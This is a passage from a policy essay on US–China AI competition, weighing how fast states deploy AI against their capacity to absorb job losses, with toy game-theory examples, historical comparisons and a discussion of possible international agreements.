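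Ding replied in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. Anthropic had claimed that a government could field new military capabilities "in weeks, not years", and he answers that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies took far longer. Electricity changed armies over decades, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He concedes that AI might spread faster if it can improve itself, but doubts it. He cites a team of three engineers at OpenAI who built a product without writing any code by hand, but for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's mistakes.

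The example shows that organizations have to adapt, but also that a small team can do this work. An AI system might be able to reorganize an insurer's records, whereas electricity could not help a factory owner redesign his factory. Ding's history is therefore a weaker guide to AI than to most new technologies.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, Sytsma (2026) asks when an early lead would grow instead of fading. He models two blocs competing over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he assumes can do any work a person can do. A bloc's output depends on its capital, the quality of its AI and how much of that AI it deploys, with quality and deployment counting equally. If two blocs have the same capital per person and equally good AI, but one deploys enough of it to have twice the other's effective labor, that bloc produces about 59% more, assuming capital receives one-third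 of income. Having AI twice as good would give it the same gain.

A lead in AI quality and a lead in deployment can also reinforce each other, because better AI is easier to deploy and wider use provides experience that improves it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader is equally far ahead in both and that imitation closes each gap by 10% a year. If each lead also adds 8% of its own size to the other every year, both gaps shrink by 2% a year and the follower slowly catches up. If each adds 12%, both gaps grow by 2% a year and the follower never catches up on its own. The full model adds limits on hardware and investment.

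Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, the follower caught up, and in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Followers did far better if they acted while the gap was still small. A lead could grow even without self-improving AI, so a state that held back deployment to protect jobs could fall permanently behind a rival with similar models.

However, the model leaves out workers who strike, vote or riot, and a leading state might lose its lead if its AI deployment provoked a revolt. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labor, the case in which job losses would be hardest to absorb.

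Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether any lead in frontier models can last. It reports that the American lead over China has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three months, and notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. But countries with equally good models can still deploy them at different speeds.

### Whether rivalry weakens restraint

If governments believe slow deployment reduces their power, they may stop protecting workers from AI. Frey thinks something like this happened in Britain. According to FEPS's summary of his account, fear of foreign rivals helped persuade the elite there to support mechanization.

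Austria had at least as much reason to worry about its rivals. Napoleon's troops occupied Vienna in 1805 and 1809, yet Francis I still opposed industry. The threat may have made him more afraid of revolution at home, since it came from a country that had executed its king. The Russian government, by contrast, dropped its opposition after losing the Crimean War. Rivalry can evidently weaken a government's resistance to industry, but three cases are too few to tell how often it does.

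American AI policy provides more recent evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) gives examples of race rhetoric, including the Trump administration's promise in an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and a submission in which Google said the government's policy decisions would determine the outcome of the global competition. In December 2025 the president signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order cannot cancel a state law. Few of these laws protect jobs, so the order is better evidence that rivalry weakens AI regulation in general than that it weakens labor protection.

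Competition with China did not override opposition from well-organized workers. New York's governor dropped her robotaxi plan two months after the order. Trump had also backed the dockworkers who oppose automated port terminals, although Klaassen and colleagues count 18 fully automated terminals in China and 27 more under construction.

### An invented example of two states

Suppose two states each choose between fast and slower AI deployment. Fast deployment has a value of 6 and slower deployment a value of 4. Fast deployment also causes unrest, which reduces its value by 1 in a state with strong absorption capacity and by 6 in a state with weak capacity. A state that deploys more slowly while its rival deploys fast loses an amount L because it falls behind.

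The strong state always goes fast because it gets 5 from doing so and at most 4 from pacing itself. The weak state gets 0 from going fast and 4 − L from pacing itself, so it paces itself unless L exceeds 4, in which case it goes fast despite the unrest.

| Cost of falling behind (L) | Weak state's choice | Weak state's result | Gain from becoming strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pace | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Pace | 2 | 3 |
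| 4 | Either | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | Fast | 0 | 5 |

In this example, rivalry pushes the weak state to deploy quickly, but it also makes a safety net more valuable. Better absorption capacity is worth 5 to the weak state when the loss from falling behind is high, but only 1 when there is no such loss. A government that fears its rivals therefore has more reason to insure its workers. It could also use police to limit the damage from unrest, if it expects that to be cheaper.

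If both states are weak at absorbing job losses, each gets 4 if both pace and 0 if both go fast. Neither wants to race, but mistrust can still make them. A state that thinks its rival will go fast with probability p expects 4 − pL from pacing, where L is its loss if it paces and the rival goes fast. If L is 10, it will go fast once p exceeds 40%. This case may better describe the United States and China, since unemployment benefits are thin in both countries, though thinner in one.

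The most uncertain number is L. The Council on Foreign Relations cites two estimates that suggest its range. In late 2025 Anthropic calculated that existing models could raise American productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. On that estimate, a country that started two years late would be about 3.5% poorer than it could have been. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, in which case the same delay would cost about 0.1%. Today's models are much better than the ones in either estimate, so the real cost is probably higher. Even a 3.5% loss would only reduce China's economy from 65% to about 63% of the size of America's.

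If Ding's theory is right, a pause of a year or two should matter little, but restrictions lasting decades could change which country leads. In the simulations where Sytsma found that leads grow, even a short delay could have lasting effects.

### Social protection as a source of strength

Jeremy Shapiro, research director of the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues in The Ideas Letter's *The Next Great Transformation* that absorption capacity gives a state power beyond what it gains from faster deployment. He writes that a society that can absorb economic shocks can sustain an industrial policy for decades and maintain public support for costly commitments abroad, while one that cannot becomes volatile and makes erratic decisions.

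Shapiro draws on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, who argued in 1944 that people whose lives the market upends will seek protection, sometimes by turning to dictators. In the early 1930s German governments stayed on the gold standard and cut spending during a depression, and the Nazis then took power. After 1945 Western countries expanded unemployment insurance, pensions and public housing. Shapiro thinks these programs allowed them to compete with the Soviet Union without constant crises at home.

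The German case supports him better than the Cold War does. The United States, which led the Western side, had a thinner welfare state than most of its allies. The Soviet Union guaranteed almost everyone a job and kept old factories running, so its workers had little reason to fear displacement, but this also held back new technology. The Cold War may therefore be better evidence of the drawbacks of job protection than of the strength that comes from social insurance.

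Shapiro also regards China's selective restraint as a source of power. He notes that China is speeding up AI in elder care, logistics and other areas short of workers while delaying robotaxis. In the two-state example, China corresponds to the weak state, which gets 4 instead of 0 because its restraint avoids unrest. This works as long as falling behind does little harm.

### Taxis, frontier models and armies

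A government can move at different speeds in different areas of AI. A robotaxi company can put thousands of drivers in one city out of work, while training a frontier model or sorting satellite images for an army displaces few people. One would therefore expect even a state with weak absorption capacity to race in areas that displace few workers and hold back on robotaxis.

Chinese policy fits this expectation. The October 2026 guidelines ask officials to control the pace of AI in labor-intensive industries, which do not include model training. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), China's latest five-year plan puts more effort into chips, computing power and robots. The government also guards its AI companies closely. When Meta bought Manus, a startup whose founders had moved from China to Singapore, Beijing banned the founders from leaving China and ordered the companies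 to undo the sale.

The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes frontier development and faster construction of data centers, while the president supports dockworkers against automated cranes. American firms spent about 490 billion dollars on AI in 2025, compared with 98 billion for Chinese firms. Both countries' armed forces are using AI for intelligence, logistics and cyber operations. Job losses are less likely to slow this military use, because soldiers can't strike over it and few voters would lose their jobs. JPMorganChase reports very little dialogue between the two countries about the risks.

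Public opposition can slow frontier AI development because it needs data centers. In a Gallup survey from May 2026, seven in ten Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. They worry about electricity bills as well as jobs. Data centers also need local permits, so a fairly small group can stop something valuable, as dockworkers can. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that American companies increasingly look abroad for sites.

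The sectors also depend on one another. Companies fund new models partly by selling existing ones, and in both countries they still spend more on AI than they earn from it. If fear of job losses slowed sales, investors might put less into frontier models, though China's government could replace some of that money. Armed forces also depend on the civilian economy. Ding's research on electricity suggests that military gains come largely from ordinary uses like logistics, which need people experienced with the technology. A state could probably restrain civilian deployment while racing to develop weapons for several years, but doing so for decades would be harder.

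### Agreeing to go slowly

Two weak states would both gain from promising to pace themselves, and neither would want to break the promise unless it expected the other to. A strong state would need a payment from a weak one to agree to the same promise. If L is 5, both deploy fast without an agreement, and the strong state gets 5 while the weak one gets 0. If both paced themselves, each would get 4. The weak state could pay the strong one 2 to slow down, and both would be better off, the strong state with 6 and the weak one with 2. But the strong state could take the money and deploy fast in secret.

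Shapiro wants governments to slow AI where its social costs clearly exceed the near-term benefits, and to phase it in gradually in health care, education and justice. He doubts they could coordinate much, because even close allies fear losing investment and talent to one another. He expects partial agreements among like-minded states, common rules within blocs, and conditions on access to large markets. The European Union could, for example, let AI companies sell there only if they paid into a fund for displaced workers. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and a shift of taxes from labor to capital, according to JPMorganChase. These measures would help a country absorb job losses without an agreement with its rivals.

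Earlier agreements to protect workers suggest what might succeed. In 1906 several European countries agreed to ban white phosphorus from matches because it destroyed factory workers' jaws. Anyone could check compliance by testing a match. Agreement on the eight-hour day was harder to reach. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on it in 1919, partly because countries feared that rivals with longer hours would undercut them. France and Italy ratified it only on condition that other industrial countries did the same, and Britain and Germany never ratified it. In 2021 over 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax for large companies, which could help governments tax the profits from AI, but in January 2025 Trump declared that the deal had no force in the United States.

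A limit on replacing workers with AI would be much harder to check than a ban on phosphorus matches. Foreign diplomats can count robotaxis on public streets, but they can't see inside an insurer's claims system. Inspectors could count layoffs, but they would have to work out which ones AI had caused, and they would miss cases where firms used AI instead of hiring. Even China's own figures for AI adoption in industry differ widely from one another.

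Computing power is easier to monitor, since large data centers use a lot of electricity and a few companies make the most advanced chips. Ding mentions that chips might one day help verify an agreement, and warns that stricter export controls would make China less willing to cooperate. But a cap on computing power would be a crude way to protect jobs, because it would restrict a doctor's dictation software along with the insurer's claims system.

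Governments could more easily verify a promise to support displaced workers, because they publish their benefit laws and budgets. Such a promise would reduce the harm from unrest instead of slowing AI. The strong state in the example would have no reason to object, since it already pays for such support.

### Ranking countries by readiness

Whether a country resembles the strong or the weak state is a matter of judgment, and the published assessments use quite different evidence. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, introduced in 2024, combines indicators of digital infrastructure, innovation, regulation, and skills and labor market policy. It ranks Singapore first, with Denmark and the United States close behind. Denmark and the United States treat people who lose their jobs very differently, so the index evidently gives that treatment little weight.

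JPMorganChase compares the United States and China in seven areas, using ratings based on its analysts' judgment. Job displacement is one of three topics in the socioeconomic area. The analysts note that youth unemployment was 16.9% in China and 8.5% in the United States in March 2026. These rates indicate how much pressure each country is under, but not how well it could cope with more. They are also not directly comparable, because the Chinese figure excludes students while the American one includes students who are looking for work.

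The Council on Foreign Relations lists relevant factors but doesn't rank countries by them. It expects flexible American labor markets to bring faster gains and more disruption, and European ones to bring slower gains and less disruption. It also doubts that governments with large deficits can easily pay for retraining. It considers China's lack of elections an advantage, because policy won't change with the political mood. JPMorganChase, however, thinks China's centralized system makes abrupt policy changes more likely. China's treatment of robotaxis, with two freezes and two resumptions in about two years, fits JPMorganChase's view better.

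Shapiro concludes that the United States, Europe and China are all poorly equipped to absorb job losses. He considers Europe the best protected because EU governments spend 19.2% of GDP on social protection, though much of that goes to pensions. The European fund he cites for retraining and inclusion has 142.7 billion euros over seven years, or about 100 euros per worker per year.

A better comparison would start with one person, such as a 30-year-old claims handler on an average salary, and show what she would receive in each country if she lost her job to AI, for how long, and how soon she could expect to find other work. Governments already publish most of the information about benefits, but nobody yet knows how many other jobs will be open to her.
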